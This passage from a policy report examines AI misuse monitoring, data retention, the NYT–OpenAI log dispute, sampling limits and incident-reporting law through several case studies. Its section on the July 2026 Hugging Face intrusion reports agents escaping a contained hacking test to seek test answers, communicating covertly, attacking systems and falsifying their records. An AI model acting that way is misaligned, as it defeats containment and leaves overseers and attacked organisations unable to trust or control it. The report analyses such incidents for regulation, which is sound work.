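According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the court's preservation order covered free and paid consumer accounts, small business teams and most API customers, but not ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers. It also did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their data.

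OpenAI's general duty to preserve conversations ended on 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to continue saving logs from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers had identified. In October 2025, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the older data.

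The publishers also wanted to examine conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. According to OpenAI, they first demanded 1.4 billion. They later asked for a sample of 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025 OpenAI changed its mind and proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

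Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that even chats unrelated to the publishers' articles could matter to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was lawful. OpenAI complied, with controls on what the publishers could copy and print. According to Anderson Kill, a law firm, the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out deleted and temporary chats, so it did not include the chats that users had tried to delete in mid-2025. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs in March 2026.

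Stein found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order protected users well enough. He also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. Six months later, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about location data in *Chatrie*. That ruling limits government searches, so it probably would not have changed the result in a private lawsuit. A newspaper's lawyers can therefore examine millions of strangers' conversations, with names removed, although none of those people is suspected of anything.

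The case shows that exceptions can override a company's promise to delete data. OpenAI's policy allows it to keep data when the law requires, and for about four months that exception applied to most of its users, few of whom had anything to do with the lawsuit. A user who deleted a chat in June 2025 could not make OpenAI erase it. Zero data retention contracts protected customers better, although a legislature could still ban them or require companies to keep logs.

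### Keep less, publish more

Privacy advocates want companies to store less data. Pfefferkorn sums up the risk of keeping it as "if you keep it, they will come". Participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion accepted that companies also need data to make their systems accurate and safe. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most chats after a short period and keep for longer the few that a reviewer has confirmed as serious misuse, though this would lose some evidence of slow-moving fraud.

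Geist mainly proposes that the law require companies to publish their user safety policies in full, including the standard for deciding when to call the police rather than only ban a user. Companies would also publish yearly totals of their disclosures to governments and police. If the published standards proved too strict, the government could set a uniform one. In a podcast that month, Geist (2026) called for an AI Transparency Act along these lines. With such a law, Canadians could have debated OpenAI's threshold before the killings, and the AI minister would not have needed to summon executives to learn it.

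Publishing a threshold could help someone stay just below it. That seems a small risk if the company publishes the legal or policy test, such as "imminent and credible risk", and keeps its detection methods secret.

Canada's Bill C-34 would partly adopt this idea by requiring chatbot operators to describe in their safety plans any criteria they have for passing conversations to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the bill would still discourage people from discussing subjects such as extremism or mental illness. The article also objects that chatbots would have to refer conversations about suicide or violence to crisis services, which might include the police because the bill doesn't explain which services are appropriate.

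EFF wants the government to get a warrant every time it seeks access to individual conversations. It also asks companies to fight bulk orders in court and to tell users about a demand before complying, so that users can challenge it. Advance notice can ruin an investigation. Anthropic notifies users unless it believes the law forbids it or the situation is extraordinary, such as an emergency.

Another safeguard would be to keep the safety regulator separate from the police. The regulator could study misuse and inspect companies, but could pass conversations to the police only with a warrant or when someone's life is in immediate danger. Aviation offers a partial model, since NASA removes names from safety reports before the aviation regulator uses them. California has no such barrier for its AI incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services can share them with other agencies, although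 the law does not require the reports to contain conversations.

### Private review without public rules

Critics reply that keeping the government out does not make a conversation private. OpenAI's staff read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats, and some wanted to tell the police. The Tyee (2026) argues that such reviewers are only as accountable as the company that employs them, and that OpenAI had no binding duty to report and no outside oversight. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* similarly objects that no Canadian regulator could examine OpenAI's decision. The same is true on a much larger scale when Anthropic bans millions of accounts under its own rules.

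Geist would accept much of this, because he also wants the rules to be public. The harder disagreement is over who checks that a company follows them. He says OpenAI should be judged on its processes and whether it followed them, but a yearly total cannot show that. Someone outside the company would have to check a sample of actual decisions, with names removed, against the policy.

For many other purposes, a regulator can ask for statistics instead of conversations, such as how many accounts a company closed for planning violence, how many of those cases it reported to the police and how long it took. Geist's own proposal includes totals of this kind, so agreement should be possible. The figures would need some care, because a count of one police referral in a small town could identify the person. Someone must also monitor conversations to produce the figures, so statistics limit what the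 government sees but not what the company sees.

### Monitoring only for the gravest threats

De Mello Barreto argues that a legal duty to monitor users may be justified, but only for threats such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. It makes sense to treat these threats differently from fraud, because police can seek a warrant after a fraud victim complains, but an investigation that starts after the release of a dangerous virus comes too late for most of the victims.

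De Mello Barreto's model is the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep certain records and report some transactions. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to get the records and the Act applied only to specific kinds of transaction. For AI, automated systems could scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse. The law could stop companies from sending unflagged conversations in bulk, set deletion dates, bar the police from using the data to investigate lesser crimes, and let users sue over improper access. He thinks courts might demand stronger safeguards than they did for banks, because conversations reveal more about a person than payments do.

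Keeping the list of threats short is difficult. The reporting threshold for cash transactions under the Bank Secrecy Act stayed at $10,000 for more than fifty years. As prices rose, the reporting requirement came to cover much smaller transactions in real terms, although nobody voted to expand it.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models because of concerns about misuse. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to report "any malicious activity". That wording is broad enough to cover a phishing email as well as a biological weapon, though the two sides may have agreed privately on a narrower meaning. A statute that named the reportable threats would leave less room for such a broad reading, but legislators could add to the list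 after another attack.

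## Whether the data reveal the heaviest users

De Mello Barreto proposes a duty to monitor only for the gravest threats, which would target very few people. A small number of persistent offenders may also account for much of the fraud and hacking that involves AI. If a less intrusive source can reveal these people, a government may not need company logs.

A source that accurately measures how much people use AI can still miss the most harmful users. A programmer who runs AI agents all day may be one of Claude's heaviest users and harm nobody, while someone planning a murder may need only a few conversations.

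### What a survey would find

Suppose 1 adult in 10,000 seriously misuses AI, and a statistics office interviews 5,000 adults chosen at random. It should expect to interview half a misuser (5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5). The chance that it interviews none is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.61

Even if everyone took part and told the truth, the survey would have about a 61% chance of finding no misusers. If it found one, the estimated rate would be 1 in 5,000, twice the true rate. The office would need about 30,000 interviews for a 95% chance of including at least one misuser, and a million to expect 100.

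Refusals and lies make this worse. If half of the misusers declined the interview and half of the rest lied, the chance of finding none would rise to about 88%. Wrong answers from innocent people could distort the estimate even more. If 1 in 1,000 of them ticked the wrong box or answered as a joke, the survey would count about five of them as misusers, and its estimate could easily be ten times too high.

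The office could find more misusers by interviewing a group in which they are more common, as the US drug-monitoring programme did in jails. If 1 in 50 people arrested for fraud had used AI in the crime, interviewing 5,000 of them would reach about 100 who had. The survey would still miss anyone the police had never caught.

Victims are easier to find than offenders because one offender can have thousands of them. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these profiles talked to at least 25,000 real people. But 25,000 people would be only about 1 in 10,000 US adults. A national crime survey could probably measure dating fraud as a whole, but it would be unlikely to pick up even an operation of this size.

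### How an average hides a heavy user

A provider's statistics can cover every account, which avoids the sampling problem, but an average can still hide extreme users. Suppose 9,999 of a chatbot's 10,000 users each send 10 messages a day, and one runs a script that sends 10,000. The average is about 11 messages a day, compared with 10 without the script, even though that one user sends 9% of all the messages.

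The provider could show this by publishing the share of messages that comes from its most active 0.01% of accounts, or the number of accounts above several thresholds. This would take little extra work, since providers already count messages to bill customers and enforce limits. If the top group contained only a few accounts, the figure could reveal something about a large customer, so the provider could widen the group or give the figure to a regulator in confidence.

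This works when each account belongs to one person. People who want to avoid attention spread their use over many accounts.

### One operation with thousands of accounts

The clearest examples come from the mass copying of Claude's outputs for distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic treats distillation as misuse when another company does it to Claude covertly and on a large scale.

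Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, the operation produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account therefore averaged at most about 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds. A person typing by hand couldn't keep that up, but a business that has connected Claude to its own software might well send as many requests. A limit low enough to stop these accounts would probably stop many honest customers too.

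Other operations spread their traffic far more thinly.

| Operation, according to Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges or requests | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | Under about 860 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, over 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | Under 6 |

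An account that sends six requests a day looks like a casual user's. A reviewer checking Moonshot's accounts one at a time for unusually heavy use would have had little reason to investigate any of them. Anthropic looks for irregular patterns in account data and tries to attribute groups of accounts to an organisation, which requires access to data from many accounts at once.

Outsiders cannot easily check these attributions, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had made similar accusations in February against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, involving more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

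Even Anthropic's figures for one operation vary widely. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude* gives an earlier count of 28.8 million exchanges through roughly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 26 exchanges per account per day. The later report mentions 3,500 accounts at the peak and a pool of nearly 5,000. The two counts cover different dates, and one may include every account ever used while the other includes only those active at a given time. A regulator that received either figure without knowing how it was calculated could badly misjudge how intensively Alibaba had used each account.

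#### Accounts, people and operations

Anthropic says Moonshot, which had 5,380 accounts, was secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's replies. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. One was an engineer building an internal system for a state-owned company. Another, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance-camera data about a single person. This customer may have been the most dangerous user in the network, but does not appear in a count of accounts, or in a count of operations, which treats all of Moonshot's activity as one.

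One account can also serve many users. Anthropic found a reseller's account through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them, a scientist, spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic does not claim that the scientist meant any harm. Ranking accounts by volume might have drawn attention to the reseller, but the scientist's hour of work would have added little to the account's total.

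An account can also serve several operations or belong to an innocent person. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In a separate case, hackers suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an API key they had stolen from a customer, so their requests would have appeared under that customer's name.

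Totals of banned accounts are therefore a poor guide to serious misuse. Closing the Moonshot network would add 5,380 to the total, while closing the reseller's account would add one. Alibaba's copying operation, the largest Anthropic has measured, used nearly 5,000 accounts, equivalent to less than 0.05% of the 11.4 million that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026.

Incident databases have a similar problem. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate that the 12 entries they had matched for 2025 on chatbots and self-harm represented between 10,014 and 110,025 individual cases. Six entries described individuals and three described safety tests, so nearly all of the estimated cases came from three broad entries, one of which was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

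Providers could report linked groups as well as individual accounts, stating how many accounts each group has, its total volume and how confident they are in the link. The main burden would be investigators' time. Companies would also need a common standard for linking accounts, or a cautious provider would appear to have more operations than one that merged accounts on weak evidence. A mistaken link could lead a provider to ban an innocent person, so someone outside the company should check a sample.

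Logs are most useful for finding rare cases when investigators know where to look. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions that it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts, some of which could have had both civilian and military uses. No survey could have found these projects. But most of them were ordinary civilian science, so a search based on where people work will bring many innocent researchers under suspicion.

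### People who use chatbots intensely

Intense personal use of AI mostly puts the user at risk, but it is relevant here because researchers have compared results from surveys, logs and an experiment on the same product.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading the text. The classifiers looked for signs of loneliness or emotional dependence, and for details such as pet names. The researchers compared "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day, with a random group of voice mode users.

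Phang and colleagues then looked more closely at about 6,000 power users whose conversations were mostly in English. Even in this group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. They warn that effects on such a small group "may not be noticeable when averaging or sampling across the whole platform".

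The researchers also surveyed both groups and received 4,076 replies. The answers differed only slightly, with power users a little more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. The difference was clearer in the logs, where power users triggered the classifiers more than twice as often as the random group on some measures, including pet names. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, and voice mode had started on phones, so the survey could easily have missed some of the heaviest users.

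#### The four-week experiment

In the second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment. They recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.32 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes.

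People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the study, after adjusting for their initial levels of both. They also scored higher for emotional dependence and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

This does not prove that the extra time caused the harm, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk. People who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.217, so time accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that change. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

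The heaviest participant averaged less than half an hour a day, so we may learn little from the results about someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day. Such a person might not have volunteered for the study.

#### OpenAI's weekly figures

A provider can estimate how common a problem is across its whole service. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives shares of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week:

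- 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania
- 0.15% show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent
- 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

The groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added. City AM's *ChatGPT* calculated that the first figure represented roughly 560,000 people a week. A survey of 5,000 ChatGPT users would include, on average, only three or four of them, even if they recognised their symptoms and were willing to describe them.

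These figures are more informative than any survey, but they don't identify heavy users. Someone who had one desperate conversation counts the same as someone who has had them every night for months. The figures also don't show whether the same people appear each week. A weekly share of 0.15% could therefore mean a yearly share of anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people appear every week, to nearly 8%, if different people do. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how often the same accounts recur, without anyone having to read more conversations.

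False alarms are another difficulty. OpenAI compares its task with testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. If 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier that finds them all but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others would produce about 10 false alarms for every 7 real cases. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier for detecting people planning a terrorist attack, who are presumably much rarer.

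#### Newer studies and the question of cause

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer but left the question of cause open. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots intensely at the start tended to continue. People who were still using them intensely a year later reported lower well-being, and spending less time with other people accounted for most of that link.

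The researchers suggest that chatbots may displace human company, but people may also turn to chatbots after losing touch with friends. The researchers can't tell which happened first, because they measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same follow-up survey. Almost two-thirds of the participants also dropped out, and they may have fared better or worse than those who stayed.

Both explanations could be partly right. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which loneliness led people to use AI companions, and continued use could then deepen their isolation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the concern that people with existing mental health problems may both use AI more heavily and be more easily harmed by it. It notes that other studies have found chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect.

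*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which researchers assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. The trial is better evidence about cause than the surveys, but only for the average participant. If 1 person in 100 were especially vulnerable, a group of about 90 would probably include at most one such person.

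A provider could test causation more directly by randomly offering a daily time limit to some of its heaviest users and comparing them with heavy users who did not get the offer. The provider would need users' informed consent, and the most dependent users might refuse. The correlation may be enough for a regulator to decide which services to examine first, but it is weak grounds for restricting what adults can do.

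### What no provider's log shows

Even perfect access to one company's logs would leave gaps. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards institute, describes some of them. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 attendees. Participants described logs scattered across computer systems, high costs and risks to users' privacy. Some said they did not know which AI tools their colleagues were using on personal devices. These comments show where experts see problems, but they don't measure how much misuse goes unseen.

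#### Open-weight models

One participant told Rao and colleagues that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Another said that people can adapt these models to produce child sexual abuse material and that many organisations don't check for this.

Criminals use open models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, reported that offenders were downloading open image models and running them on their own computers. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold to criminals under the name WormGPT. One ran on xAI's Grok, so xAI might have noticed it. The other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

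None of this shows what share of criminals prefer open models. The consultant used Claude to build the surveillance system in Mali, and that is the only reason Anthropic learned that the system ran on local models. If he had used open models from start to finish, no AI company would have had a record of the project.

Police could record which models they find on computers seized in fraud and hacking cases. This seems the best option, though it would be slow, need trained staff and cover only people who were caught. Governments could also require cloud companies to record who rents enough computing power to run large models. That would collect data on many ordinary businesses and miss anyone with a powerful computer at home. Restricting new open releases would not affect models people have already downloaded, and would hurt the researchers and small companies that depend on open releases.

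#### Zero data retention

A provider that stores none of a customer's conversations, an arrangement called zero retention, must still measure the customer's usage to bill for it. So it can usually tell that a customer is a heavy user, but not what the customer is doing. Anthropic lists abuse of zero retention among the ways researchers linked to hostile states routinely get around its controls.

Requiring providers to keep all conversations for 30 days would narrow this gap but reduce confidentiality, and logs that customers store themselves help less when the customer is the wrongdoer. As a less intrusive first step, providers could check who a customer is before agreeing to zero retention, and check again if the customer's use suddenly rises. This would delay some legitimate customers and would not stop a criminal who had taken over a respectable company's account.

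#### Resellers

When a reseller passes on requests from many people, the provider's log may show only the reseller. But *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes proxy services that save their customers' requests and sell the logs, so a competitor might be able to buy conversations that a regulator could not get from the provider.

Anthropic can require proof of identity when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from a country where it does not offer Claude, and it bans accounts that fail the check. These checks make large networks of fake accounts more expensive to run, but they also create a store of identity documents that hackers could steal, and they could exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents.

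Authorised deployers raise a milder version of the problem. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and tells them. A deployer could give each user a random number and attach it to all of that user's requests. The provider could then see whether one person had sent most of the suspicious requests, without learning that person's name. The number would also let the provider build a history of each user, so it should probably change every few months. Illegal resellers would ignore any rule requiring these numbers.

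#### Use split between providers

The dating-app studio divided its work between several companies' models. Claude wrote the fake profiles' messages, about 2.36 million in two weeks. Another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio paid to make the apps look authentic, and a third model edited the profile pictures. Anthropic notes that each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so no single one revealed the deception. The company that supplied the image model would have had even less evidence of it.

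Copying can be split in the same way. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Zhipu aimed one campaign mainly at another US company's best model and used Claude mostly to grade the answers.

Providers can narrow this gap by exchanging details of accounts they have confirmed as abusive, as Anthropic did with other AI companies in the dating case. A regulator or another trusted body could also compare scrambled versions of payment details and internet addresses from several providers, so that no company saw another's customer list. The greatest harm would be to people wrongly identified as abusers, who might lose access to every major chatbot at once. They would need a quick way to appeal, and a provider should have to confirm a match with its own evidence before closing an account.

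Measuring intense personal use requires a different method, because most heavy users have done nothing wrong and companies have no good reason to exchange their names. Someone who spends two hours a day on each of three chatbots looks like a moderate user to all three companies. Researchers could pay volunteers to install software that records how long they spend on every chatbot, but not what they type. Such a panel would need tens of thousands of people to include many extreme users, and those who hide their use from their families might be the least willing to join.

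## Whether reporting rules would have caught known cases

A survey will almost certainly miss a person who uses a chatbot to plan a murder, but one report from the provider could reveal them. Whether the provider must send that report depends on the wording of the law and on when the provider notices the misuse. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to check whether reporting rules would have covered them.

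Only Article 55 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 need testing in detail. Article 55 covers providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses California's definition, so any case that falls outside SB 53 also falls outside the RAISE Act. Article 73 of the EU Act covers only high-risk systems, which none of these cases involved. The US federal demand of October 2026 probably had no legal force of its own.

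### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal later reported that, over several days, her messages had described gun violence. OpenAI's staff discussed whether to tell the police, but the company decided not to and banned the account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". It judged that the account did not meet the standard of "imminent and credible risk" that its policy requires for a police referral.

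On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people and wounded 25 others, most of them at the local secondary school, then killed herself. OpenAI has since said that she got around the ban by opening a second account.

Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* reports that OpenAI officials met a representative of the British Columbia government on 11 February. The meeting, arranged weeks earlier, was about opening an office in Canada. The province says the officials did not mention that OpenAI might have evidence about the shootings. On 12 February, OpenAI asked the province for contact details for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

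#### What the lawsuits allege

Much of the rest comes from lawsuits whose claims no court has ruled on. Western Standard's *Law firm provides update on Tumbler Ridge family* summarises a claim filed in March by the family of a wounded 12-year-old. The family alleges that about 12 employees saw a risk of serious harm in the posts, that OpenAI's leaders rejected a request to inform the Canadian police, and that ChatGPT gave the attacker advice on weapons and methods.

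The British Columbia government sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 21 September. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the province makes a similar allegation about reviewers and leaders, and wants OpenAI to produce the attacker's chat logs. OpenAI had given the logs only to the RCMP. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to let her government see them.

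A week later, CityNews said in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) that media reports had suggested the chatbot coached the attacker. If it did, the case involves a failure of OpenAI's safeguards as well as misuse by a customer.

Altman apologised in April for not telling the police. OpenAI had said in February that it was reviewing its referral criteria. Its current policy does not require a specific target, method and time, but the risk must still be imminent and credible. Few people outside OpenAI and the police have seen the conversations, so it is hard to check whether the new wording would have changed the decision.

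#### Which reports were due

No law required a report in June 2025. Article 55 began to apply that August, and SB 53 in January 2026. Even if both had been in force, they probably would not have required a report, because nobody had yet been hurt. Canada's privacy law allowed OpenAI to tell the police but did not require it to.

The shooting itself did not meet California's definition either. SB 53 covers a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and this attack had 33 victims. The law also covers only certain kinds of catastrophe, and a shooting by a person is not one of them. A Canadian copy of SB 53 would therefore not have caught the case that prompted the debate, although one expert told Global News that Canada should model its regulation on California's law.

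The EU's definition comes closer to covering the known cases, because it includes events that indirectly lead to a death. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* says the Commission considers an indirect causal link sufficient. A law firm's note republished on Mondaq, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, adds that the draft includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. The guidance covers Article 73, but Article 55 uses the same definition.

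If the attack had happened in France, OpenAI might therefore have owed the AI Office a report. The EU's Code of Practice allows ten days to report a death, and OpenAI had connected the attacker with its service by 12 February at the latest, so the report would have been due by about 22 February. But OpenAI would first have had to accept that ChatGPT may have contributed to the deaths, which is what the families are suing it over. It is also unclear whether Article 55 covers deaths outside the EU.

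#### What a regulator would have learned

If a law had required OpenAI to tell a safety regulator about the June ban without naming the user, the regulator could not have sent anyone to her home. It could have learned that OpenAI's staff disagreed about the threshold, then asked how often they disagreed and how the company stopped banned users from returning. The answers might have led to a better policy before February, though eight months is a short time for a regulator to notice a pattern and get a company to act on it.

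The police would have needed the user's identity and the relevant messages, and could have acted within days, so a duty to inform a regulator would not have replaced a call to the RCMP.

Canada's Bill C-34 would make chatbot operators count the warnings they give the police. That count would have left out the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI gave no warning. It would be more useful to count the cases in which a reviewer recommended a warning and a manager decided against it. If the families' allegations are true, the Tumbler Ridge case would have been in that total by the end of June 2025.

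### An extortion campaign with no deaths

In August 2025, Anthropic published a threat report describing a group of criminals who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations in a single month. The victims included healthcare institutions, emergency services and government agencies. According to Mediafax's *Inteligenţa artificială devine o unealtă majoră pentru infracţiuni, avertizează Anthropic*, Claude wrote ransom demands designed to pressure the victims psychologically, and the criminals asked for more than $500,000. Anthropic closed the accounts, updated its detection tools and shared information with the authorities.

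SB 53 was not yet in force, but it would have made no difference. If all 17 organisations had paid $1 million, the total would have been $17 million, less than 2% of the law's $1 billion damage threshold. People also directed the attacks, which would probably have put them outside the law's scope even if the damage had been large enough.

It is less certain whether the case had to be reported under Article 55, which had just begun to apply. Nobody died, and stealing data does not irreversibly disrupt a hospital. Serious harm to property also counts, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that "property" seems to mean physical objects. Stealing the medical records of many Europeans might be a serious enough breach of fundamental rights, but the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 counts only large-scale and significant interference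 with those rights.

The Code of Practice offers a stronger basis for requiring a report. Its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies even if the model's involvement led to the breach only indirectly. LawAI thinks this includes attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. But the Commission's guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", so a provider could reasonably decide that it doesn't have to report a customer's use of the model to break into another organization.

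Data-breach laws probably required some of the victims to report the thefts. But a hospital would seldom know which AI model its attackers had used, so regulators would have learned little about Claude from those reports. In this case, Anthropic voluntarily gave governments more information than the law clearly required.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The next case began in July 2026 with a test by OpenAI, not with a malicious user. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off and the models confined to an isolated environment. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said the models were looking for the answers to the test.

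Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the dates from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference:

- 4 July: AI agents overload an internal OpenAI server. OpenAI repairs the flaw they had exploited and deletes messages they had left for each other.
- 8 July: The agents find another way to communicate, and begin attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure.
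- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that autonomous AI agents have attacked it. OpenAI contacts Hugging Face without realising that its own models are responsible.
- 19 July: OpenAI discovers the attack on its own systems.
- 20 July: OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials. Hugging Face has already done so, and OpenAI realises that the two incidents are the same.
- 21 July: OpenAI publishes its first account.

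OpenAI and two independent research organisations followed with fuller reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

#### Whether the EU was owed a report

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026). LawAI says that OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office. Both accounts could be true if the report arrived after the blog post or if Benifei didn't know about the report.

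OpenAI probably had to report the breach if the Code's cybersecurity provision covers attacks by a model. The breach was serious. About 1,200 agents were involved, about 700 of them joined the attack, and some falsified the records of what they had done. The deadline would have been 25 July, five days after OpenAI understood what had happened. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for missing it.

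OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply. The Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, and the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies to a model that escapes from a contained test. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that a Commission official thinks the Act can apply if the escape affects the EU market.

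OpenAI's decision to report this incident doesn't show that it will report others. In May its agents had flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI says OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office.

#### Whether California was owed one

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tested the case against the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share a definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require death, injury or enormous damage, so only the fourth, which covers deceiving the developer, could apply.

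That category has three conditions, and all must be met:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was not publicly known whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. The falsified records make this condition much easier to meet.
2. The deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it. This is arguable, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills but not whether they would deceive it or attack a real company.
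3. The deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest to satisfy, since the damage was limited and nobody was physically hurt.

If all three were met, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, which put the deadline at about 4 August. The detailed technical reports came out three weeks later. OpenAI's investigators presumably knew some of the facts earlier, but under the law a company must still decide whether an event shows increased catastrophic risk when it may not yet understand the event. A company's lawyers could easily conclude that no report was due.

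California's executive order N-9-26 directs a state agency to recommend changes to the state's definition that would cover losses of control like this one.

### The visa applications and the false murder tip

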